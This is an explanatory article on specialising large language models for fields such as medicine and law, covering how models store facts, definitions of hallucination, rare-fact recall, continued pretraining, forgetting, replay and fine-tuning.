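# Domain specialisation of large language models (LLM+X) and hallucination in specialised tasks

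## What does it mean to specialise a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Developers train these models on broad collections of text, so the same general model can draft a letter, fix a program or answer a question about tax law. Domain specialisation means adapting a general model to a single field, such as medicine, law or chemistry. Researchers also write "LLM+X" for the pairing of language models with a field X.

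Much of the interest in specialised models comes from the hope that adapting a model to a field will increase its knowledge of that field and reduce fabrication. Testing this requires clear definitions, because people use "medical AI" for quite different software systems and "hallucination" for several kinds of mistake.

### From predicting words to answering questions

*LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, defines an LLM as a model that estimates the probability of each possible next token, given the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is close to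 zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another, to lower the penalty. The training text already contains each next token, so nobody has to label the data.

Developers call this stage pretraining, and it takes most of the computing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six openly released models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights) and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The team attributes most of the model's knowledge to pretraining.

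A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may follow a medical question with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Developers correct this with further training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example questions or instructions paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's own outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Either technique can also specialise a model if the examples come from one field.

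### How facts end up in the weights

Training stores facts in the model's weights, rather than in a table, as a by-product of learning to predict text. This happens because encoding a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, reduces the model's prediction error on text about that subject.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies to observe this process. Each fictional person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. No attribute could be inferred from the others, so the model had to memorise them. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to link particular attributes to particular names only after this plateau.

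During the standstill, the model was forming the internal pathways that recall depends on. An early attention layer, which lets the model use information from earlier tokens, combines the pieces of a name into one internal representation. The feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, then use that representation like a key in a lookup table, and a late attention layer picks out the attribute needed to complete the sentence. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the standstill disappeared. The models had only 44 million parameters and were trained on artificial text, so the timings will not carry over to commercial systems, though earlier studies found similar lookup behaviour in larger models.

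Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that a fact spread across billions of parameters is difficult to inspect, verify or update. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a one-billion-parameter model during pretraining and found that it kept forgetting some facts as it learned others.

A model may also store a fact but fail to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently framed questions about it, two of them in reverse (which band played its first gig at this club, as well as where the band first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded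 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (generating intermediate text before the answer). Developers are likely to prioritise Wikipedia in training, so the contents of a specialist journal may not be stored nearly as well.

### The LLM+X label and a stricter definition

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses "LLM+X" for research that combines language models with other disciplines. The survey covers finance, healthcare and law, which it groups together because all three depend on long professional training, hold confidential data, mix text with tables or images, carry legal risk, and need decisions that people can explain and defend as fair. LLM+X research has since spread well beyond these three fields. The review by Ye and colleagues covers subjects from philosophy and marketing to civil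 engineering.

The label identifies the field a model has been exposed to, but not how the model was adapted to it. The usual reference for that is the survey *Domain Specialization as the Key to Make Large Language Models Disruptive* (Ling, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; final version in *ACM Computing Surveys*, October 2025). It defines domain specialisation as customising a general model according to a field's data, augmenting it with the field's knowledge, optimising it for the field's objective and regulating it by the field's constraints.

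Medicine shows how the four parts differ. Imagine a clinic that follows patients after bariatric (weight-loss) surgery.

- **Data** are the texts in which the work happens: referral letters, laboratory reports and prescriptions, with their abbreviations and house style.
- **Knowledge** is what a competent clinician brings to those texts, such as which operations impair the absorption of which vitamins.
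- The **objective** is what counts as a good answer here. A list of tests should catch deficiencies early without sending every patient for every test, and a fluent essay on nutrition would miss the point.
- **Constraints** are the rules that hold however good the answer is, among them patient confidentiality and the law on medical devices.

A model could do well on one part and badly on another. For example, it might read the clinic's abbreviations perfectly but lack the current guideline.

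The definition is also broad in the techniques it covers. Ling and colleagues count three families of technique as specialisation: connecting a model to outside knowledge, crafting its prompts, and fine-tuning it. The first two can leave the model's weights unchanged. So a hospital that adds a guideline search to an unmodified general model has carried out domain specialisation under this definition.

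### One medical question, three arrangements

The imaginary clinic might well ask which routine laboratory tests a patient should have every year after bariatric surgery. This question appears in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the question goes to a specialised model, meaning one whose weights developers have trained further on medical text or tasks. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) gives Google's Med-PaLM 2 and the open-source MedAlpaca as examples. With no other help, the model produces its list, and any references it gives, from what its weights retain from training. If a professional society revised its schedule after that training ended, the answer will not reflect the change.

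OpenEvidence, a service for physicians, is a specialised tool, meaning a product for one field built around one or more models with its own sources, search and instructions. It works by retrieval, finding relevant documents when a question arrives and placing them in the model's input. The physician gets an answer, such as a list of tests, with references attached. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that the tool returned to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not apply the more demanding check of whether the references support the clinical claims next to them.

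The physician could instead ask a general model with web search. Feng and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody has adapted the model's weights to medicine or chosen a medical library for it to search. The model reads the pages the search returns, which may include a medical society's guideline and a private clinic's marketing.

The finished answers can look much alike. Feng and colleagues reproduce two answers to the bariatric question, unlabelled, as the judging physicians saw them. Both recommend yearly testing for life and cite the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery. But for the second year, one recommends tests every six months and the other recommends annual tests. A reader cannot tell from the prose what kind of system wrote either answer, or which schedule is right.

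A specialised tool need not contain a specialised model. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Doctorina, the clinical product tested in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), has parts with names like "doctor agent", but the release in the study ran on general OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5. Its medical specialisation came from how its makers divided up and directed the work. OpenEvidence, by contrast, may put a specialised model inside a specialised tool. Its chief executive says the company is training its own AI for cancer care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*.

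The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues preferred OpenEvidence to the three general models on accuracy and four other measures. The study compared a whole product with general models that had search, so the result reflects the product's sources, instructions and engineering together. It does not show whether medical training of the weights would have helped. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and most of the questions came from its own users.

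### What counts as a hallucination

A knowledge hallucination is a false or unsupported statement about the world that a model presents as fact. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model replies that the shop is known for its unique collections. In the biography experiments, Zucchet and colleagues found that models began making overconfident predictions about people absent from their training data as soon as they had learned facts about the people in it.

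Contradicting a supplied document is a different failure. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a model reads a text that says Google was founded in 2001, but answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but contradicts the text. A contract summary needs to be faithful to the contract, and checking it against outside facts would miss this kind of error. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) separately tests a borderline case, in which the document lacks the value the user wants and the model supplies one anyway. If a model gives a potassium reading that appears nowhere in a patient's laboratory report, it is being unfaithful to the report and also inventing a fact about the patient.

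A model can reason wrongly even when all its facts are correct. For example, it may correctly recall that a drug's dose is 2 mg per kilogram, but then tell the doctor of a 70-kilogram patient to give 160 mg instead of 140 mg. A calculator would have prevented this error, but better reference material would not. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts a related fault, self-contradictory reasoning, as a type of hallucination called "logical inconsistency", so published hallucination totals may include errors that have little to do with knowledge.

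Definitions of hallucination differ sharply over outdated knowledge. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo instead of Paris. They don't count this as hallucination because the answer is consistent with the training data. They judge hallucination against the training data and the input, and use "factuality" for truth about the world. This distinction is useful in practice because the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will make up less, but it needs new information to learn about Paris.

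Outsiders can seldom see what a commercial model was trained on, so an evaluator who finds a wrong drug dose usually cannot tell whether the model made it up, copied an error or reproduced an old guideline. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about Wikipedia material, which they assume every major model was trained on, and about things that do not exist. Evaluators in medicine or law more often compare answers with an expert's or with a published source, and they can count outdated and invented answers as the same kind of error unless the questions include dates.

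### Closed-book answers, abstention and multiple choice

Test conditions matter as much as definitions. In closed-book answering, the model uses only its weights, without documents or search, as the specialised model did with the bariatric question. This is the natural way to test what a model learned in training, but it may be a poor guide to how well a tool that looks things up will perform. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) therefore gives separate scores for answering from the weights, using search, staying faithful to a supplied document and working with images, although it also averages the four into a single headline number.

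Abstention means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, and it is the right response to the question about Storyhouse. Developers can train models to abstain, as the K2 Team did when it used reinforcement learning to teach its largest model this and other skills. But a model that refuses every question never hallucinates and is useless, so comparing models by their error counts means little without the number of questions each one declined.

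Multiple-choice tests hide much of this. The model picks from a short list, so it cannot invent a drug or a court case of its own. If the format has no "don't know" option and no penalty for mistakes, a lucky guess scores as much as a known answer, and blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to write the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training. Feng and colleagues also object that exam-style questions are hypothetical and tend to oversimplify the clinical situation. A high mark on a medical licensing exam is therefore decent evidence that a model can recognise medical facts, but weak evidence of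 how it will answer a physician's open-ended question.

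## Why might general training text be too broad for specialised work?

The usual argument for specialising a model starts from what its training text contains. Ling and colleagues observe that this text tends to over-represent widely discussed topics and under-represent highly specialised ones, which makes the specialised topics hard for a general model to learn. Four premises lie between that observation and the conclusion that someone should train a specialised model:

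1. The facts that specialists need are rare in general text.
2. How well a model recalls a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in training.
3. Training on more of the field's text therefore improves recall.
4. The improvement is worth its cost.

Most of the research concerns the link between how often a fact appears in training text and how well a model recalls it. Even if that link is real, further training may not be the best response, so the other premises need their own evidence.

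### How much general text belongs to one field?

For *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), a study of models assembled from separately trained experts, researchers collected 3.2 million full-text medical papers, which came to 9.5 billion tokens. Large general models now train on around 15 trillion tokens, as the largest K2-Horizon model did. If developers put every one of those papers into such a training set once, the papers' share would be

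9.5 billion ÷ 15,000 billion ≈ 0.0006, or about 0.06%.

That is one token in roughly 1,600. The true share would be somewhat higher, because the 9.5 billion figure is a count of units separated by spaces, and models split many words into several tokens. Other fields are smaller still. The precedents and statutes behind *LegalMidm* (2026), a Korean legal model, total 534 million tokens, or less than 0.004% of 15 trillion.

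General corpora already contain a good deal of specialist writing, though, even if it makes up a small share of the text. The *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) lists the preprint archive arXiv among the sources for a general model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, describe the open Dolma corpus as including academic publications alongside web pages, code and books. So a team that trains an astronomy model on arXiv preprints may be using papers that the base model was already trained on.

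Many of a field's facts also appear outside its journals. Thousands of health websites, for example, repeat the usual dose of a common painkiller. The premise that a field's facts are rare in general text therefore holds for only some of them. Researchers use the term "long-tail knowledge" for the many facts that each appear rarely, and the rest of the argument is about those.

### Does recall depend on frequency?

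In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this on models whose training data are public. For each question in two sets of factual questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents naming both Dante and Florence. They then asked the models the questions without giving them any documents to consult. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25% correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents and found that only 33% contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant.

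Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the pattern arises simply because questions about obscure things are harder. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents but hardly changed on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. These results make it likely that frequency causes better recall, although the retraining covered only one fairly small model.

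Developers of commercial models seldom release their training data, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject appears in it. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of relationship, such as who directed a film or what a person's occupation was. Accuracy generally rose with the popularity of the subject, except on questions that a model can guess from a name, such as which country something is in.

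Model size made little difference on the 4,000 least popular questions: a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter one 16%, and GPT-3 19%. Kandpal and colleagues did find that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with size, but so slowly that, extrapolating from the trend, a model would need an absurd number of parameters to reach competitive accuracy. They give that number as a quadrillion in one part of their paper and a quintillion in another.

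### Have larger models flattened the curve?

Those results describe the models of 2022. Newer models recall many more rare facts, but rarity still matters.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated checker looked up each reference, and the researchers scored it from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. Across 16 models of known size, the scores roughly followed

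quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation. Its coefficients imply that making a model ten times larger helps as much as having some 1,600 times more literature on the topic. That comparison undersells repetition, however, because new papers on a topic mostly add new facts and do not restate old ones.

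The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Across all 24 topics, however, its scores had almost no correlation with the amount of literature, because it did well on nearly all of them. Its scores changed little over most of the range but dropped steeply for at least one very obscure topic. The study is observational, and its first author co-founded the company that makes the reference checker, although the other authors carried out the validation.

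Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, also found that larger models can answer more obscure questions. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and put them to 93 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the sixth tier correctly, and the best models answered 22–28% of the seventh. Li assigned questions to tiers according to which reference models failed them, so the low scores in the highest tiers are partly a result of the sorting method.

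Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models recalled no more of these rare facts than older models of the same size, within statistical error. Waiting for a better small model may therefore do little to improve recall of rare facts, even though small models keep improving at reasoning.

Larger models can also recall part of an answer and miss the rest. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on long-tail facts with more than one verified answer. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 recalled no verified answer on 81% of questions, compared with 8.5% for the 397-billion-parameter version. But the larger version answered only 32% of questions completely, up from under 2% for the smaller one.

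Calderon and colleagues, who tested storage and recall of facts separately, found that rarity reduced Gemini 3 Pro's recall more than its storage. The model stored 94.5% of the facts taken from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, against 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. But without thinking, it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Thinking narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. If specialist facts behave the same way, models already store some of the knowledge they appear to lack, and better recall might recover it without new training text. That may not hold for facts found only in specialist journals.

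Models also do not always invent more about subjects they recall less well. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested what models could state about 600 entities that varied in how well documented they were. GPT-5.4 recovered 47% of the reference facts about the best-documented entities and 34% about the least-documented. But 69% of its statements about the least-documented entities were correct, compared with 62% for the best-documented. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on the least-documented entities by both measures.

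### Would more of the field's text help?

A model needs capacity to store additional facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies and counting the bits they stored. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so a birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

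At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model holds 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain in their combined 20 billion or so words. By that estimate, the 9.5 billion words of medical papers would fit easily in the same model, unless research papers are much denser in facts than textbooks.

Other studies have produced estimates different from 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained about 3.6 with random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for very small models memorising random labels. These estimates differ by less than a factor of five, and even the lowest gives a model with tens of billions of parameters enough space for a field's literature.

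Too little repetition is a more serious obstacle than limited capacity. A finding reported in a single paper appears only once per training pass over the corpus, far short of 1,000 appearances. The rest of the corpus matters too. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven of every eight training tokens "junk", the model's capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold if each useful fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3-fold if each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text, similar to putting a trusted website's address above each article, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

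*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) found that a model can abruptly start to learn a set of facts once they make up enough of its training text. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text and trained a 70-million-parameter model on the result. When biographies made up 25% of the mix or less, the model memorised almost none of them. Above 30%, accuracy began to climb. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even when training continued until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training lowers the total prediction error, and until the biographies reach a certain share, using capacity on the web text lowers it more.

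The required share falls as models grow, so these percentages do not apply to a medical corpus that makes up 0.06% of the training data of a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time). They do suggest that frequency alone is too simple a measure, and that concentrating a field's text can work where adding the same text to a vast general mix would not.

Collecting more general text looks much less promising. Kandpal and colleagues judged that making a dataset five times larger would usually bring only small gains. They also compared five corpora and found that facts rare in one tended to be rare in the others. Their evidence and the capacity experiments both support using targeted text, but the latter used small models and fictional people. Researchers still have to test, field by field, whether training on a field's text helps in practice.

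### Is the gain worth the cost?

Continued pretraining, which further trains a model to predict the next word in a field's texts, can be expensive. *AstroMLab 4* (2025) reports that this stage took about 168,000 hours of processor (GPU) time for an astronomy model with 70 billion parameters. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $336,000 before data preparation and testing.

Retrieval is a cheaper alternative to further training. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares the trade-offs. Knowledge trained into the weights doesn't slow the answer, but developers have to train the model again whenever the knowledge changes. Retrieved knowledge can be updated easily without retraining, but retrieval slows the answer and depends on finding the right document. For rare facts, retrieval can also help a small model outperform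 a much larger one. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, Mallen and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model given a retrieved passage beat GPT-3 working from memory. Models' poor recall of rare facts is therefore as much a reason to give them documents as to train them further.

The gain from specialising may also be short-lived, because the next general model could overtake the specialised one. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) built its specialised model on the general Llama-3.1-8B, which already recalled more astronomy than earlier specialised astronomy models. This can be consistent with Li's finding that models of a given size have not gained rare facts over time, because that finding is an average and model families differ widely around it. Llama 3.1-70B, for instance, scored as well as Li's trend would predict for a model around four times its size. A developer might therefore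 gain as much from choosing a model family with good recall as from waiting for the next release.

Broad training text may also be useful for specialised work. A model that advises on tax needs arithmetic, and one that takes medical histories has to follow a rambling account of symptoms. Much of the text that teaches these skills comes from outside the field. Gu and colleagues note that developers keep the share of specialist data small partly because a larger share may damage abilities learned from other text. Ling and colleagues warn of severe forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later training. Neither group measures how much breadth helps in a particular profession, so losing it remains a plausible drawback that each project would have to measure.

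### Reasons that do not concern public facts

Even a general model that recalled every published fact would lack some of the information needed for specialised work. A hospital's patient records and a law firm's contracts are absent from public training text because their owners keep them private, so making a general model larger does not add them. Ling and colleagues point out that organisations often regard such material as a core asset that must never leak into a general model. This is a good reason to adapt a system privately, but a weaker reason to train the weights, since a private search over the same files may be enough.

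Professional style is another reason general training text may be too broad. Prescriptions, court judgments and online chat follow different conventions, and two firms in the same business may disagree about what makes a good answer. A model can get the law right and still draft a contract that a law firm's partners would reject for its style.

Local rules are rare in general training text. They also vary from place to place, so a model may have learned several correct laws or social norms and still need to pick the one that applies. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that models can do well on bar exam questions but often hallucinate about local statutes, lower-court procedures and rarely cited cases.

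Running costs can also favour a specialised model, because an organisation may want a small model that runs cheaply on its own computers. Li estimates that a general model with a tenth of the parameters would score about 16 percentage points lower on the test questions. That loss may be acceptable if the missing facts are about film directors and football clubs, provided further training can supply the facts the organisation needs. The experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that small models need a high concentration of specialist text more than larger models do.

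### Rare facts and undocumented practice

Badhe and colleagues divide long-tail knowledge into four overlapping kinds. Linguistic knowledge concerns languages and dialects with little written text, and cultural knowledge concerns places and communities with little presence online. Domain-specific knowledge belongs to a profession or technical field. Temporal knowledge covers events after a model's training ended and history that few people now write about. A Korean lawyer's question about last month's amendment to a local ordinance could involve all four.

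Badhe and colleagues' domain-specific category contains two things that need different remedies. One is facts that are written down but rare, such as the signs of an unusual disease. The researchers cite a study in which open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases in a set of patient cases, even with the relevant signs in the prompt. Medical papers describe such diseases, so more medical text could plausibly help.

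The other is practice that people seldom write down, such as how an experienced clinician works through a diagnosis or how a court office actually handles a late filing. A nurse at the imaginary weight-loss surgery clinic might know which patients will ignore a letter about their blood tests and need a phone call. Training on all 3.2 million medical papers would not teach a model this. Someone at the clinic would first have to record it as worked cases or written instructions.

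## How is a general model trained for a field?

Developers usually train a general model for a field in stages. They continue its pretraining on text from the field, fine-tune it on questions with answers, and sometimes add reinforcement learning. Each stage changes weights the model learned earlier, so it can lose general knowledge as it gains specialist knowledge. Developers put much of their work into limiting that loss.

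### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining repeats the original next-token training on a field's own text, such as medical papers or court judgments. The loss adds up the penalty −log p over all the tokens of a document:

L = −Σₖ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Here xₖ is the k-th token, which the model predicts from the tokens before it. For example, if training raises the probability of "B12" in a sentence about a vitamin deficiency from 0.05 to 0.5, the penalty for that token falls from about 3.0 to 0.7.

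The training loss counts every token equally, whether it belongs to a finding or a page header, so developers need to select and clean the text from an archive before training on it. They typically remove duplicates, scanning errors and boilerplate, and some cut much more. *AstroMLab 2* (2024) kept only the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each paper for several of its astronomy models, because these sections often hold the most relevant information.

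The balance between sources also matters. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on a legal corpus in which one case-law dataset supplied about 82% of the text. Training on that corpus exposes a "legal" model to a lot of case law but relatively little regulation. For their German corpus, they capped how much any one source could contribute.

### How much does a specialised model forget?

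The next-token loss on cardiology papers does not measure a model's knowledge of French history, so training on those papers alone cannot detect when a change to the weights improves the model's predictions about cardiology but damages its knowledge of French history.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which have specialised versions for programming (Qwen2.5-Coder) and mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math). The researchers gave each general model and its specialised version the same multiple-choice questions, counted those that only the general model got right, and subtracted the number expected from guessing. Without this correction, two models that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would seem to show 25% forgetting.

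The Coder models forgot 6.4–8.0% of all the questions, depending on their size, and the 7-billion-parameter Math model forgot 12.9%. Counting only the questions that the general model could answer, the share forgotten fell from about 13% in the smallest Coder model to 9% in the largest, and was about 21% in the Math model. The Math model's worst area was the liberal arts, where it forgot 20% of the questions and newly answered only 1.6%.

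Average scores hide much of this forgetting. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model forgot the answers to 7.6% of the questions but newly answered 6.2%, so its overall accuracy barely changed. A newly learned grammar rule doesn't help a user who needs to know about a drug interaction the model has forgotten.

Some of the forgotten facts may still be in the weights. When Harmon and colleagues prompted the Coder models like ordinary chatbots, the models sometimes answered a question about US presidents with program code. Showing them a few worked examples first reduced the apparent forgetting. The figures above come from tests with such examples.

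### Mixing general text back in

The standard remedy is replay, mixing general text into the field's text so that the training loss covers both. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) reports that replay is widely used in continued pretraining and often remains effective, but on a fixed training budget, every general token replaces a specialist one.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, proposed a way to choose the mix. They define the mixture ratio as

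R = field tokens ÷ (field tokens + general tokens).

A mixture ratio R, the share of specialist text in the training data, is feasible if, by the end of training, the loss on the field's text has fallen and the loss on general text is no more than a small tolerance ε above where it started. General loss usually rises at first and then recovers, so the recovery must also have begun. The Critical Mixture Ratio is the largest feasible R. Using less specialist text than this wastes part of the training budget, while using more raises general loss by more than ε.

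To estimate the ratio, they pretrained their own models on 200 billion tokens, then trained them on 20 billion more in various mixtures. The losses followed the curve αRˢ + β, where α, s and β are fitted constants, so they could predict the losses for other mixtures from a few trials. For finance, the critical ratio was 29.8% for a model with 460 million parameters and 34.9% for one with 940 million. For academic papers, it was 36.7% at the smaller size, probably because the general text already contained more of them. In each case, roughly two-thirds of the training text should be general. However, all the models had 3.1 billion parameters or fewer, and the ratio depends on how much damage the developer will tolerate.

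Larger and newer models seem to need less replay. Thede and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on German text, using about 12 billion tokens in each run. Without replay, its loss on general text rose by 0.419, and its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 10.8 percentage points. With replay, when general text made up 32% of the mix, the loss rose by only 0.019 and accuracy fell by 3.9 points. The model still learned German almost as well, with a loss of 1.807 compared with 1.793 without replay. The difference was small partly because the model trained without replay had already gone through its German text more than twice and had little left to learn from it.

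The same researchers tested a method that adjusts the mix of specialist and general text during training. It scores each passage by how much worse the current model predicts it than a reference model does. The reference is a fully specialised model for specialist passages and the original model for general ones. The model then trains on the highest-scoring half of the candidate passages. At first every general passage scores zero, because the model has not forgotten anything yet, so it trains mostly on specialist text. By the end, general text makes up 19–32% of each batch.

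When Nemotron-12B trained on legal text, its general loss rose by 0.071 with this method and by 0.125 with a fixed 10% of replay, for equal learning of the legal text. But on the German task, Qwen3.5-9B lost 6.1 points on general tests with this method and 3.9 with the fixed 32% mix. Qwen's original training data are not public, so the researchers replayed Nvidia's instead, which may have protected the wrong abilities. The method is also more complex than using a fixed share of general text, because it needs a fully specialised model before it can start. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

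### Adding the specialist text earlier

Replay limits the damage from specialising late. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the DatologyAI Team tested whether specialising earlier is better. They had 300 million tokens each of chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. In one arrangement, they pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on general text, then trained it on one of these collections alone. In the other, they also mixed that collection into pretraining, at up to 5% of the tokens, before the same final stage.

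Early mixing lowered the final loss on unseen specialist text by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. The gain on proofs was enough for the one-billion-parameter model to overtake a model three times its size that had seen no proofs in pretraining. On chemistry, it closed only 23% of the gap with the larger model. The team attributes this to chemistry text being closer to ordinary web text. Adding replay to the final stage did not remove the advantage of early mixing.

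The team's explanation is that general text lets a model see the specialist text more times before it overfits, or gets better at the training passages and worse at new ones. A model trained on the specialist text alone began to overfit after about five passes. With general text mixed in, the same passages could appear dozens of times before this became a problem. This helps because a model needs many repetitions to learn a rare fact, but only an organisation that pretrains its own model can benefit. The team estimates that the smaller model recovers the extra cost after processing about a trillion tokens for its users. A hospital or law firm is unlikely to reach that volume and will usually start from someone else's finished model.

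### From raw text to questions and answers

A model can learn from a field's text and still answer questions about it badly. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) continued the pretraining of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on raw text from biomedicine, finance or law. After further fine-tuning on specific tasks, the adapted models beat the original in all three fields. When prompted without this fine-tuning, however, they scored lower on average than the original in biomedicine (41.7 against 44.2) and finance (57.6 against 58.6), though higher in law (35.0 against 34.2). The paper calls the harm to prompting drastic, which is too strong for these numbers.

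To address this, the researchers turned each document into a reading-comprehension exercise. A program searched the text for patterns and turned them into tasks. If "Therefore" joined two sentences, the task was to decide whether the first implied the second. A title became the answer to a request for a summary, and a sentence full of technical terms became the answer to a request for a sentence using those terms. Each document gained about two tasks on average. The researchers then mixed in general instructions, in equal parts for biomedicine and law and at two to one for finance. These models outperformed the original LLaMA-7B in all three fields. Developers can now use a language model to write much better exercises than this program did.

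Supervised fine-tuning goes further and trains on the answers alone. For a question x with the desired answer y, the loss is

L = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

The sum includes only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns how to respond to a question without being trained to predict the question itself.

Fine-tuning is a good way to teach behaviour, such as following instructions, laying out a discharge letter or showing the steps of a calculation. Much of the training data may be unrelated to the field. In *AstroMLab 4*, questions and answers about astronomy made up 22.0% of the fine-tuning data, slightly less than the 22.7% from general reasoning datasets.

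Fine-tuning is a less dependable way to teach facts, because a few thousand examples cover only a small part of a field and include most facts only once. Cheng and colleagues found that MedAlpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on medical questions, beat the original on some medical tasks but not consistently. Some researchers also worry that training a model on unfamiliar facts encourages it to invent others.

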